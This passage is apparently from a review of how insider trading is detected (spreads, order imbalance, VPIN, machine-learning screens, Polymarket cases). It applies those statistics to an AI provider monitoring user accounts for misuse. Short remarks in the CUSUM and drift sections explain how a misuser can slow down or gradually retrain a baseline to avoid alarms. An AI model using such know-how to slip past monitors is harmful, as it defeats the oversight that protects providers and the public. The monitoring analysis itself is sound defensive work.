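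Order imbalance passed every version of the test, predicting urgent insider trading about equally well with or without FINRA's involvement. Spreads and price impact did not, because their link with insider trading depended on FINRA's involvement, which is the pattern the bias would produce. Kyle's lambda, for example, did not predict insider trading in cases without FINRA. Ahern infers that FINRA's program responds to changes in spreads but overlooks patterns in orders, and suggests that it might work better if it used them.

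One other robust measure in the 2018 working paper was the *autocorrelation of order flow*, which is high when purchases tend to follow purchases and sales tend to follow sales. Autocorrelation was lower when insider trading was urgent. Ahern's explanation is that when purchases usually follow purchases, dealers learn less from each new one, so low autocorrelation goes with orders that carry more information. This fits a theory of how dealers set prices, but it doesn't support the idea that hurried insiders produce long runs of identical orders.

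In the published abstract, from 2020, Ahern names a different pair, order imbalance and the effective spread, as the robust predictors when information is short-lived, and says that no measure is reliable when it is long-lived. The working paper had tied the effective spread, among other measures, to FINRA's involvement. Only order imbalance is in both pairs, so it is the best supported of the three measures.

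Other checks also found little sign of bias. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta separately examined cases that began with tips under the SEC's whistleblower programme, which pays people for information, and cases involving many companies, where unusual trading in any one of them is less likely to have started the investigation. The signals behaved much the same in both. The 2016 version of their paper also argues that, because stocks looked unusually easy to trade on insider days, selection could explain the result only if regulators were most suspicious when markets looked calm.

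That argument makes the failures more convincing than the successes. A regulator that searches for wide spreads would make spreads look like better detectors than they are, so such searches can't easily explain why spreads fail to detect patient insiders. Both results remain somewhat uncertain because Ahern's unflagged days may include insider trades that nobody discovered. The activist study avoids the problem because every investor who crosses the threshold has to file, however ordinary their trading looked.

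### Traders with only a few hours

Between 2010 and 2015, hackers broke into the three largest US newswire companies and stole corporate press releases before publication. They and their associates had at most a few hours to trade on the earnings news, and made more than $100 million. Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2019), in *Price Revelation from Insider Trading*, used the break-ins as a natural experiment. A company usually releases its news through a single newswire, and the hackers had access to different newswires at different times. The researchers could therefore compare earnings announcements that passed through a hacked newswire with those that didn't, without needing to know which trades regulators had caught.

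Volume, volatility, effective spreads and realized spreads were all higher for the exposed announcements. Order imbalance, price impact, Amihud illiquidity, Kyle's lambda and a later, volume-based version of PIN showed no reliable difference. The hackers probably traded on only some of the exposed announcements, which would dilute any effect across all the measures, so dilution doesn't explain why volume and effective spreads differed and order imbalance did not.

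| Who traded | Time available | Volume | Spreads | Order imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahern: slow events | 43 days on average | Higher (all events) | No reliable signal | No reliable signal |
| Ahern: urgent events | 4 days on average | Higher (all events) | Effective spread higher | Higher |
| Collin-Dufresne and Fos: activists | Weeks | Higher | Lower | Not reported |
| Kacperczyk and Pagnotta: SEC cases | About 7 days from first trade to news | Higher | Lower | Lower (2017 version) |
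| Akey and colleagues: hackers | A few hours | Higher | Effective spread higher | No reliable signal |

Spreads widened for the hackers and in Ahern's urgent events, but narrowed for activists who could choose which days to trade. This supports the prediction that a visible signal depends on urgency, although Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's last-minute tips are an exception. There is much less agreement about which measure to use. Order imbalance, the most robust measure in Ahern's study, fell in one of the other studies and did not change in another.

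Volume rose in every group, but for patient traders this is partly because they picked busy days. A monitor that flagged every busy day would flag many when nobody had inside information. The hackers' case is more persuasive because they could not move the announcement to a busier day. They could still choose which companies to trade, though, and Akey and colleagues found that the stolen news affected prices only in shares with high institutional ownership, which are generally easier to trade.

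The regressions estimate how much a measure differs on average between days with and without informed trading. That is not enough for a working alarm, which would also require choosing a threshold and counting how many insider days it catches and how many other days it flags by mistake.

### A day as a window

Each daily measure in these studies covers a short period compared with a record of several months, but it already combines hundreds or thousands of trades. A ten-minute burst could easily disappear in that total, even though a one-day burst could show up.

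Suppose a share normally trades 2,000 times in a 390-minute day, with 1,000 purchases and 1,000 sales, and an insider makes 100 extra purchases within ten minutes. The day's order imbalance rises from zero to 100 out of 2,100 trades, or 4.8%, well below the average of 11.1% in Ahern's sample. Those ten minutes would normally have about 26 purchases and 26 sales, so the imbalance within them rises to roughly 66%. If dealers respond by doubling a four-cent spread for the same ten minutes, the day's average quoted spread rises only to 4.1 cents.

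Daily figures can't show whether a shorter window would have detected the insiders. A minority of the court filings also give only a range of trading dates, and Ahern spread the shares evenly over each range, which obscures any concentration of trading on a single day.

Shortening the window also changes what a measure captures. Ahern calculated Kyle's lambda in eight ways, four from individual trades and four from five-minute blocks. Under the stricter measure of urgency, only two of the eight still predicted insider trading. Both were based on individual trades, but the other two trade-by-trade versions failed, so finer data helped only with some formulas.

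## Do surge measures and trained detectors do better?

The usual measures may have missed insiders so often partly because a daily figure is too slow and too coarse, and partly because each measure captures a single symptom, such as a wide spread, and leaves out what else was happening in the market. Researchers have tried to fix both problems with faster measures of lopsided trading and with methods that learn from examples or compare investors with one another.

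### VPIN

PIN, the probability of informed trading, typically takes months of daily counts to estimate. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O’Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, describe a version that updates many times a day. They call it VPIN, for volume-synchronized probability of informed trading, because it divides trading into buckets of equal volume instead of periods of equal time. If V is the number of contracts in a bucket, and V_B and V_S are the numbers that buyers and sellers initiated, then over the latest n buckets

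VPIN = Σ|V_B − V_S| / (nV).

For example, if five buckets of 1,000 contracts each have imbalances of 200, 100, 300, 600 and 800 contracts, the total imbalance is 2,000 and VPIN is 2,000/5,000, or 0.40. The next bucket replaces the oldest one. If its imbalance is 700, the total rises to 2,500 and VPIN rises to 0.50.

Easley and colleagues set each bucket to a fiftieth of a typical day's trading volume and average over 50 buckets, so VPIN usually covers about a day of trading. When trading speeds up, the buckets fill faster and VPIN covers a shorter period. On May 6, 2010, a very busy day, VPIN updated 137 times instead of the usual 50, and by 12:17 p.m. it covered only the previous half-day.

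The calculation also requires an estimate of how much of the volume came from buyers. Easley and colleagues use bulk classification, which splits each minute's volume by how far the price moved. Half of the volume counts as purchases if the price didn't change, and 84% does if it rose by one standard deviation.

### The flash crash

In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and quickly recovered. The VPIN team studied a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index. In *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* (2010), they argued that in the hours and days before the crash, VPIN captured increasingly "toxic" order flow, meaning orders that tend to cost dealers money. Their 2012 paper reports that VPIN reached an extreme level at least two hours before the crash.

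"Extreme" here means above the 90th percentile of VPIN readings. By definition, one reading in ten is that high, or about five on an average day, though high readings tend to cluster. The percentiles came from a sample that ran into 2011, so nobody could have calculated them on the morning of the crash. Easley and colleagues also had a financial interest in VPIN and had applied for a patent on it.

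Even if VPIN reliably warned of crashes, that would not show that it detects insiders. Easley and colleagues use "information" to mean anything that briefly makes trading unbalanced or faster. In futures markets, that could be many investors hedging at once.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, repeated the analysis and disputed that VPIN had warned of the crash. The VPIN team had written that the measure reached its highest level in history by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the crash began. Andersen and Bondarenko found that it had exceeded that level on 26 earlier days, or 4.3% of the days since January 2008, and reached its record only after the crash. An alarm set at the pre-crash level would have gone off about once a month. These figures are for an older version of VPIN, which counts all of a minute's volume as purchases if the price rose and as sales if it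 fell. With bulk classification, VPIN had exceeded its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days.

Andersen and Bondarenko also argue that VPIN rises when trading speeds up, even if purchases and sales stay balanced. Suppose a bucket holds 40,000 contracts and the price is equally likely to rise or fall each minute. At 2,000 contracts a minute, a bucket covers 20 minutes. In the older version of VPIN, the rises and falls mostly cancel out, so the average imbalance is 18%. At 20,000 contracts a minute, a bucket covers only two minutes. Half the time the price moves the same way in both minutes and the imbalance is 100%; otherwise it is zero. The average rises to 50%, although orders are no more one-sided than before. Bulk classification gives lower averages, about 10% and 33% if price changes follow a normal distribution, but the increase is just as steep.

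When Andersen and Bondarenko removed this effect from the older version by using blocks of equal volume instead of minutes, higher VPIN went with *lower* volatility. They accept that heavy trading can be a response to lopsided orders. But anyone can observe volume directly, so VPIN is useful only if it adds information beyond volume. In a later reply, Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) report that VPIN did not help predict volatility once they controlled for current volume and volatility.

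Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) reject the criticism in a rejoinder, also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They say that the criticism is aimed at a method they do not advocate, an analysis they never performed and conclusions they did not draw, and that independent research supports them. Their 2012 paper gives an example of high VPIN without heavy trading. On March 14, 2011, during the Fukushima nuclear crisis, VPIN reached the 97th percentile by 3 p.m., and the index fell about 2.5% that night on light volume.

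This example suggests that VPIN does not always track volume, but it is only one case and does not answer the objection about false alarms. *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals* checks bulk classification against a more accurate record of who initiated each trade, and finds it less accurate than a standard rule based on price changes. The paper also attributes VPIN's ability to predict volatility entirely to classification errors. Akey and colleagues found that VPIN also failed the more direct test of the newswire break-ins.

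### PIN and busy days

*A comparison of some structural models of private information arrival* (Duarte, Hu and Young, 2020) shows that PIN also misclassifies heavy trading as informed trading. In the earlier PIN example, uninformed traders place an average of 150 purchases and 150 sales a day, and private news adds 100 orders on one side on 30% of days. Suppose that good and bad news are equally common, and that 200 purchases and 200 sales arrive in one day. The orders balance, so nothing suggests that anyone has private news, but the model's probability of private news that day is 79%. With 210 of each, the probability is 99.8%.

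This happens because the model allows too little variation in ordinary trading. In the model, uninformed purchases and uninformed sales each stay within about 12 of their average on most days. The model gives almost no probability to 200 purchases and 200 sales on a day without news, while news would explain one of the two numbers.

In a 2018 manuscript of the same paper, which covers New York Stock Exchange stocks from 1993 to 2012, Duarte and colleagues found that purchases and sales had around 550 times the variance that the PIN model implies. They then calculated the model's probability of private news for each day and compared it with a deliberately crude rule, which treats news as certain on days with above-average turnover (here, the number of trades) and absent on all other days. For the typical stock, this rule alone explained about 59% of the variation in the model's probabilities,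 and above 70% in data after 2006.

Two alternative models did better. GPIN lets the usual amount of uninformed trading change from day to day, and OWR, named after Odders-White and Ready, combines order imbalance with price changes. Measures of turnover explained only 4% to 10% of the variation in these models' probabilities. Order imbalance and the size of price moves explained much of the rest, as one would expect if the models respond to private information. Duarte and colleagues also checked the models against trades by company insiders that an existing method classes as opportunistic, and against whether price changes later reversed. OWR performed somewhat better than GPIN, though GPIN still seemed to identify private information from orders alone.

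### Learning from known informed trades

PIN and VPIN both start from a theory of how informed traders behave. In *Informed Trading Intensity*, Bogousslavsky, Fos and Muravyev (2024) instead trained a machine-learning model on a class of informed trades to find the patterns that distinguish them. Their measure, informed trading intensity (ITI), rises before earnings reports, mergers and other news.

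Bogousslavsky and colleagues attribute ITI's success to nonlinearities and to interactions between informed trading, volume and volatility. In an interaction, what one measure indicates depends on the level of another. The invented figures below show the share of days with informed trading in a market where the four kinds of day are equally common.

| | Small price moves | Large price moves |
|---|---|---|
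| Heavy volume | 10% | 2% |
| Light volume | 2% | 10% |

Informed trading occurs on 6% of heavy-volume days and 6% of light-volume days, so volume alone doesn't help detect it. The size of price moves alone doesn't help either. But using both measures together can pick out days on which informed trading is five times as likely as on the others.

Real patterns are unlikely to be this neat. But volume was high both when activists bought patiently and when the newswire hackers traded in a hurry, so telling the two apart requires other measures, such as spreads.

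A rise in ITI before announcements is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the model detects insiders, because many people without inside information also trade ahead of expected news. A model trained only on activists' trades, which were made when spreads were narrow, might also count a wide spread as evidence against informed trading when it should count as evidence for it. Bogousslavsky and colleagues say that their approach can also be used to study impatient informed trading, the kind that Ahern found the older measures were better at detecting.

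### Comparing investors with themselves and with others

A regulator, unlike most observers, can often see who placed each order and what else those investors have done. In *A machine learning approach to support decision in insider trading detection*, Mazzarisi, Ravagnani and colleagues (2024) used such records for Italian shares around takeover bids. The team included researchers from Consob, Italy's market regulator. Their methods are unsupervised, so they don't learn from cases already labelled as insider trading.

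One method groups investors by their trading activity and looks for sudden changes shortly before a takeover bid, comparing each investor's trades with their own past trades and with those of similar investors. For example, someone who usually buys €2,000 of shares at a time might put €80,000 into a company two weeks before a bid. The purchase is a burst for that person but would be routine for a large fund. If hundreds of other small investors did the same that week, perhaps after a newspaper recommended the shares, the comparison with similar investors would make the purchase look less suspicious.

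Ravagnani, Lillo and others developed a related method that needs only each investor's position in the shares over time. *Dimensionality reduction techniques to support insider trading detection* (2024) describes how the method compresses these positions into a few common patterns and then tries to reconstruct each investor's history from them. A poor reconstruction means the investor traded unusually. The method then applies further conditions to pick out investors whose trading could point to inside information about the bid.

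Mazzarisi and colleagues also search for small groups of investors who trade in step before a bid and may belong to an insider ring. *Needles in a haystack* (2025) applies a similar idea to company employees, directors and officers, and flags pairs and clusters whose trades coincide more often than chance would explain. Such evidence could help prosecutors, because one person is more likely to cooperate when several face charges together.

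An estimate of how often trades would coincide by chance has to account for limits on when people can trade. If two executives each trade on 20 of the 2,500 trading days in a decade, choosing their days independently and at random, the probability that they share at least five is about one in 3.6 million. If company rules restrict both of them to the same 500 days, the probability rises to about one in 1,600. Among 1,000 such executives there are nearly 500,000 pairs, so about 300 innocent pairs would share at least five days. An investigator who didn't know about the rules would expect none.

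Looking only at the weeks before major news also raises the base rate. *Needles in a haystack* cites an estimate that insider trading by people within companies accompanies one in five mergers and acquisitions and one in twenty earnings announcements. But investigators usually learn the date of a takeover bid only when the company announces it, so a search that starts from the bid can help them decide whom to investigate but comes too late to stop the trades.

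### Prediction markets

On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. A "yes" contract pays $1 if it does and nothing if it doesn't, so its price is roughly the probability that traders assign to the event. Anyone can see each trade and the account, or wallet, used to make it, but not the owner's name. An outsider can therefore compare each account's trades with its earlier ones, as a regulator can on a stock exchange.

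*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) compares several methods published in April 2026. Mitts and Ofir's screen combines five features, including the size of a bet relative to the trader's other bets, its timing and its profit. They estimate that traders made about $143 million in anomalous profits. Because the screen uses profit, it can't flag anyone until the contract has paid out.

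Gomez-Cram and colleagues replayed each account's history 10,000 times with the direction of its bets chosen at random, to test whether its real profits exceeded what luck would explain. About 3% of accounts passed, and 44% of those still qualified on events the researchers had set aside. However, the test measures skill from any source, so an expert on basketball can pass as easily as someone with military secrets. It also excludes accounts that traded on fewer than ten events, so it misses a person who opens an account to use one secret.

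To find those people, Gomez-Cram and colleagues use a separate rule, which flagged 1,950 new accounts that bet heavily on a single event and then went quiet. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. The rule had flagged three accounts that bet on events there, and the main account's profit matched the figure in the indictment to the dollar. The charge is an allegation, and one match doesn't show how many of the other flagged accounts are innocent.

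These methods all work after the event, but *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) proposes a system to detect informed trading while a market is still open. It would combine a version of VPIN, order imbalances over five minutes to an hour, and details such as whether a wallet is less than two days old. Its training labels come from an information leakage score, the share of the total price change that happened before the news became public. If a contract opens at $0.20, reaches $0.60 just before the news and eventually pays $1, the score is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5.

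Nechepurenko has not validated the score on confirmed cases, and had not trained the detector when the paper appeared. In a pilot with 725 markets on political, corporate and regulatory events, positive scores were less common than in a control group made up largely of sports and similar markets, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This is probably because Nechepurenko did not have the actual times of the news and instead used a point 24 hours before each market settled, which is before the result of a football match but often hours or days after the news of a political event became public. None of the markets in Nechepurenko's list of publicly reported insider cases met the conditions for a valid score.

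Many of those cases involved contracts on whether something would happen by a deadline, so Nechepurenko developed a version of the score for them. The price of such a contract tends to fall as the deadline approaches and nothing happens, which can make the score negative even if nobody bet against the event. Correcting for this drift moved the typical score for one group of regulatory decisions from −0.21 to −0.02. Nechepurenko could still calculate a score for only 88 of 12,708 markets in *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), and only 12 of those scores stayed stable after small changes to the assumed time of the event. Just one of 32 markets linked to reported cases received a score, 0.012, which means that the price had hardly moved before the news.

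One market in the pilot shows how a surge can mislead. Its contract, on whether a public figure would appear in a release of official files, scored 0.57. One wallet had made 93% of the "yes" purchases before the release, but it had traded in more than 5,100 markets since 2022 and looked like a professional trader's account. Two days after the release, the price fell from $0.53 to $0.22 in 767 trades, then recovered the next day. Nechepurenko attributes the swing to a disagreement over whether a photograph counted as one of the files under the contract's rules.

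## When does a short window carry more evidence than a long one?

Ten minutes of one-sided trading can be hard to detect in a day's order imbalance, while the insider in Kyle's model, who trades gradually, is easier to detect over a whole day than over four minutes. Both results follow from how signal and noise add up over time, and the same arithmetic applies to an AI provider monitoring its accounts.

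### Matching the window to the misuse

Suppose a provider takes a reading from each account every hour, such as the number of requests a classifier marks as hacking-related, and subtracts the account's usual level. An innocent account's readings then vary around zero with standard deviation σ. Assume for now that they are normally distributed and independent from hour to hour. Misuse raises each reading by δ for L hours.

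A monitor adds up the readings over a window of W hours. If the window contains all of the misuse, the total rises by δL. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of σ√W, which grows more slowly than W because high and low hours partly cancel out. The misuse therefore raises the total by

z = δL / (σ√W) standard deviations, for W ≥ L.

Making the window longer than L adds noise but no more signal, so this score falls. A shorter window that lies entirely within the misuse scores δ√W/σ, which rises as the window lengthens. The score is therefore greatest when W = L, where it equals δ√L/σ. With σ = 1, a short intense burst and a slight month-long rise give these scores:

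| Misuse | 4-hour window | 720-hour window (a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 3 per hour for 4 hours | 6.0 | 0.45 |
| Rise of 0.2 per hour all month | 0.4 | 5.4 |

Neither window is better in general, because the burst shows up only in the 4-hour totals and the slow rise only in the monthly total.

The formula also shows that a misuser can lower the score by working slowly. Spreading the burst's total rise of 12 evenly over the month leaves the monthly score at 0.45 but cuts the score in any 4-hour window from 6 to 0.03, so someone with a fixed amount of work to do can avoid detection in both windows. Slowing down helps less if the misuser wants to do as much as possible. Keeping the highest score in any window at 5 allows a total rise of 10 in four hours and 134 in a month, so a misuser who takes 180 times as long can do only 13 times as much.

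### The cost of looking often

A score of 6 would be overwhelming evidence if a provider checked one account once, but a provider that checks a million accounts in each of the month's 180 four-hour windows makes 180 million checks. About one in 740 checks of innocent accounts scores above 3, so an alarm set at 3 would go off by chance about 243,000 times a month. To expect only one false alarm a month, the provider needs a threshold of about 5.7. If it instead checked each account's monthly total once, a threshold of 4.75 would be enough.

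The burst's average score of 6.0 is just above its threshold, and the slow rise's average of 5.4 is above the lower monthly threshold. Noise typically shifts a score by about one in either direction, so the provider would catch the burst 61% of the time and the slow rise 73%. Making 180 times as many checks raises the threshold by only about one standard deviation, because very high scores are so rare under a normal distribution.

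A provider that doesn't know how long misuse will last can use both windows. Allowing half a false alarm a month for each raises the thresholds to 5.83 and 4.89, and the detection rates fall slightly, to 57% and 68%. Using the 5.7 threshold for both windows would catch the slow rise only 37% of the time.

Walther (2021), in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*, reviews the general version of this problem. The *scan statistic* is the highest score in any window of any length. In a long record of n readings, the highest innocent score among windows of length w is close to √(2 log(n/w)), so short windows produce the highest scores by chance because there are more of them. A single threshold high enough to allow for this is too strict for long windows. Lowering the threshold as the window gets longer fixes the problem with almost no loss of sensitivity in short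 windows. Not knowing when a signal will occur makes it harder to detect, but not knowing how long it will last adds little to the difficulty. Walther warns, however, that the simplest correction goes too far in records of realistic length and makes very short bursts harder to detect.

Fixed windows can also split a burst. If the misuse runs from 2 to 6 a.m. and the windows change at 4 a.m., each window contains only two hours of it and scores 3 instead of 6. Starting a new 4-hour window every hour avoids this and raises the threshold to at most 5.9, still below 6. Astronomers have the same problem with gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of radiation that satellites detect by counting photons. *Poisson-FOCuS* (2022) describes a method that efficiently searches every possible window. The method works better than a fixed grid of windows when the burst doesn't line up with the grid, and nobody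 can know in advance whether it will. *Gamma-ray burst detection with Poisson-FOCuS and other trigger algorithms* (Dilillo and Ward, 2023) reports simulations in which the method also detected more bursts than algorithms modelled on those of two space missions.

### CUSUM

E. S. Page's method of adding up past readings, published in 1954, avoids fixing the window. It is known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give the general version, which adds up how much more likely each reading would be after a change than before it. For normal readings with a standard deviation of 1, it comes down to a simple rule:

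1. Subtract an allowance k from the new reading, usually half the rise that the monitor should detect.
2. Add the result to a running total.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

The running total is Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k). Without misuse, readings reduce the total by k on average, so it stays near zero. If the average reading rises by more than k, the total climbs. In the run below, k is 0.5, h is 5 and misuse begins in hour 5.

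| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

The alarm goes off in hour 10, although no single reading reaches 3, a common limit for Shewhart's rule. The reset in hour 4 discarded the earlier readings, so the final total covers exactly the six hours of misuse. The total is always the highest that any window ending at the current hour would give, after subtracting k for each hour in the window.

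Raising h makes false alarms rarer and real alarms later. A standard approximation gives these figures for k = 0.5 and a rise of 1 per hour:

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms, one account | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 hours (2 weeks) | 8 hours |
| 5 | 940 hours (39 days) | 10 hours |
| 8 | 19,000 hours (2 years) | 16 hours |
| 18.5 | 700 million hours | 37 hours |

One false alarm per account every two years adds up to about 52 an hour across a million accounts. Reducing that to about one a month requires the threshold of 18.5.

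The delay grows slowly as false alarms become rarer, because it depends on the logarithm of the time between them. If γ is the average number of readings between false alarms and D is the average evidence in each reading after the change, the shortest possible delay is about ln γ / D. For a rise of δ in normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, D = δ²/(2σ²), so halving the rise quadruples the delay. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, where the rise was a tenth of a standard deviation, a related method took about 500 readings to detect the change.

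No method has the shortest average delay for every possible starting time. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts that Gary Lorden therefore proposed judging methods by their worst-case delay, and showed that CUSUM comes close to the best possible result when false alarms are very rare. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by that standard. These proofs assume independent readings and known distributions before and after the change.

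With CUSUM, a provider still has to choose what to look for. If k = 0.5, a rise of 0.2 still leaves the total falling by 0.3 an hour on average, so the slow month-long misuse would rarely trigger an alarm. The 4-hour burst adds about 10 to the total, well short of the 18.5 needed for an alarm. To catch both, the provider would have to run several versions with different values of k.

Researchers have begun applying CUSUM to language models. *SafeDream* (2026) adds up weak risk scores over the turns of a conversation, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) looks for long runs of unpredictable text in a prompt instead of isolated spikes. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) examines how quickly a monitor can notice that a model has started making things up. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, the theoretical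 minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, and every detector missed more than two-thirds of cases. Itkin attributes much of the gap to the detector's score, which captured less than a quarter of the available evidence. The study also shows that a monitor that checks every token needs a very low false-alarm rate per check. A typical reply has about 120 tokens, so keeping false alarms to 1% of replies requires a rate of about 0.01% per token.

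### A few strong cases among a million accounts

Adding up all accounts dilutes a burst, just as a window that is far too long does. The 4-hour burst adds 12 to the total for a million accounts, but the standard deviation of that total over four hours is √4,000,000 = 2,000, so the score is 12/2,000 = 0.006. A thousand accounts would have to produce the same burst in the same four hours to reach a score of 6.

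The total across accounts is useful when misuse is faint and widespread. If an attacker raises the readings of 10,000 accounts by 0.6 an hour for the same four hours, each account scores only 1.2, but the total scores 12.

There is also a middle case, in which too few accounts are involved to affect the total and none of them stands out alone. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, analyse a method for this that they trace to the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. *Higher criticism* compares the number of significant results with the number expected by chance:

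HC = √n × (share significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

For the psychologist, HC is −0.4, so there is no sign of a real effect. Donoho and Jin calculate HC for many values of α and take the highest result.

Suppose 300 accounts in a million each have an average score of 3 because of misuse. The combined score for all accounts is 300 × 3/√1,000,000 = 0.9, which is unremarkable. A score of 3 isn't enough to identify an account, since about 1,350 innocent accounts would score higher. But only about 32 accounts would score above 4 by chance, and misuse adds about 48 more. That gives an HC of about 8.5, which is very strong evidence that something is wrong. It doesn't show which accounts are responsible, because about 40% of those above 4 are innocent.

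Donoho and Jin found that the most informative level is often well above the typical score of the real cases, because high scores become rare faster among innocent cases than among real ones. This is why it can make sense to look above 4 when the misused accounts average 3.

In the large-sample theory, the best approach depends on how many accounts are misusing the system. Out of a million accounts, the dividing lines are very roughly 30 and 1,000 misusing accounts. Below 30, the highest single score works as well as higher criticism. Between 30 and 1,000, higher criticism can detect weaker misuse than the highest score can. Above 1,000, the overall average starts to be useful.

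### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose only one account in 100,000 is misused, and a monitor flags 90% of misused accounts and 0.1% of innocent ones. Among a million accounts, it flags nine of the ten misused accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. Only 9 of the 1,009 flags are correct, or 0.9%. In general,

share of flags that are correct = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f),

where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

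Improving detection hardly helps, since catching all ten misused accounts would raise the share of correct flags only to 1%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or nine of every million innocent accounts.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about software that looks for network break-ins. In Axelsson's example, a small office's computers generate a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If the software detects all 20 and raises one false alarm per 100,000 innocent entries, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If detection falls to 70%, the share drops only to 58%. But with one false alarm per 1,000 innocent entries, about 2% of alarms are real even with perfect detection, and Axelsson expects that staff would stop paying attention to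 them.

Requiring more evidence before acting can help. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. In the example with a million accounts, a second check with the same accuracy would leave about eight misused accounts and one innocent one flagged, if its errors were independent of the first check's. The errors often wouldn't be independent, because ordinary security research that triggers one hacking classifier will probably trigger another.

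Raising the threshold also increases the share of flags that are correct. The 0.1% false-alarm rate corresponds to a threshold score of about 3.1. If the ten misused accounts each produced the 4-hour burst, a threshold of 5.7 would catch about six of them with one false alarm a month, so about 86% of flags would be correct. But this result depends on innocent usage following a normal distribution even at its extremes.

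### Bursty, heavy-tailed and drifting usage

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of an AI hosting platform over a year and found that traffic to most models was bursty, with busy periods tending to follow busy periods. One heavy user spent most of a month on a few models but briefly tried many others, possibly because software was choosing between models. On one popular model, many users became active at about the same time. The researchers suggest that some may have been linked accounts splitting traffic to stay within the platform's limits, so even coordination between accounts doesn't necessarily mean an attack.

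When busy periods last for several hours, noise accumulates faster than √W. If each hour's reading has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous hour's, the 4-hour burst's score falls from 6.0 to 3.4, and the slow rise's from 5.4 to 1.8. The long window's score falls more because innocent busy periods have more time to build up. If the provider kept its old thresholds, it would expect about 100,000 false alarms a month from the 4-hour checks and 56,000 from the monthly ones, instead of one from each.

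*Heavy tails* cause a different problem. A distribution has heavy tails when extreme readings are much more common than in a normal distribution, as when a company occasionally submits a large batch of work. If one hour in a million contains an innocent batch that adds 12 to an account's readings, a million accounts produce 720 such batches a month, and each looks exactly like the 4-hour burst. These batches barely affect an account's monthly total, so heavy tails weaken the evidence from short windows most.

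Milder departures can matter too. In *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem*, Köhne and Mies (2025) consider noise that is zero at some times and normal at others, like an account that is often idle. They show that, with this noise, a standard way of setting thresholds for many windows at once is almost certain to raise an alarm on an innocent account if the record is long enough. Ignoring the shortest windows can prevent this, but makes short bursts harder to detect. They propose thresholds that work for a wider range of noise without setting a minimum window length.

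Averages can also drift when there is no misuse. Nixon and colleagues found that the median reply shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100 over the year, and users began sending requests closer together. A growing business whose readings rise by 0.2 per hour would get the same monthly score as the slow misuse. Usage also varied by hour and by day of the week, so it is fairer to compare a Sunday night with other Sunday nights.

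Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that monitors of deployed models should look for changes in how new readings depend on earlier ones, because each interaction can affect the next. A baseline that keeps updating can adjust to innocent drift, but it may also adjust to slow misuse. Axelsson mentions that an attacker can cause this deliberately by gradually training a detection system to classify the attack as normal behaviour.

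Customers also differ too much for a single baseline. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests to one model on Alibaba's cloud service. Changes in those clients' activity explained much of the variation in the total. Traffic to another model was bursty on Monday and Tuesday and steady by Thursday. *FineServe* (2026) likewise found that burstiness differs by type and size of model. A threshold that suits one customer or model may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another.

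### Simple thresholds against sequential tests

Setting the threshold from real examples avoids assuming a particular kind of noise. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether a simple monitor set up this way could compete with more elaborate methods that accumulate evidence.

Their monitor uses a verifier, a separate model that estimates after each step whether the output is safe. A step can be a token, a stage of reasoning or a turn in a conversation. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the estimate falls below a fixed threshold. The researchers chose the threshold using examples with known outcomes, picking the most sensitive setting that kept false alarms within a chosen limit. With a 5% limit and 199 safe examples, the threshold can produce at most nine false alarms on those examples. This method keeps the false-alarm rate within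 the limit on average, and a stricter version does so with high probability.

The rival method, e-valuator, estimates how much more likely the verifier's scores so far would be for a bad output than for a good one. It raises an alarm when this ratio is high enough. If the estimates are accurate, at most 5% of good outputs will ever reach a ratio of 20, however often the monitor checks. A second version sets its threshold from examples.

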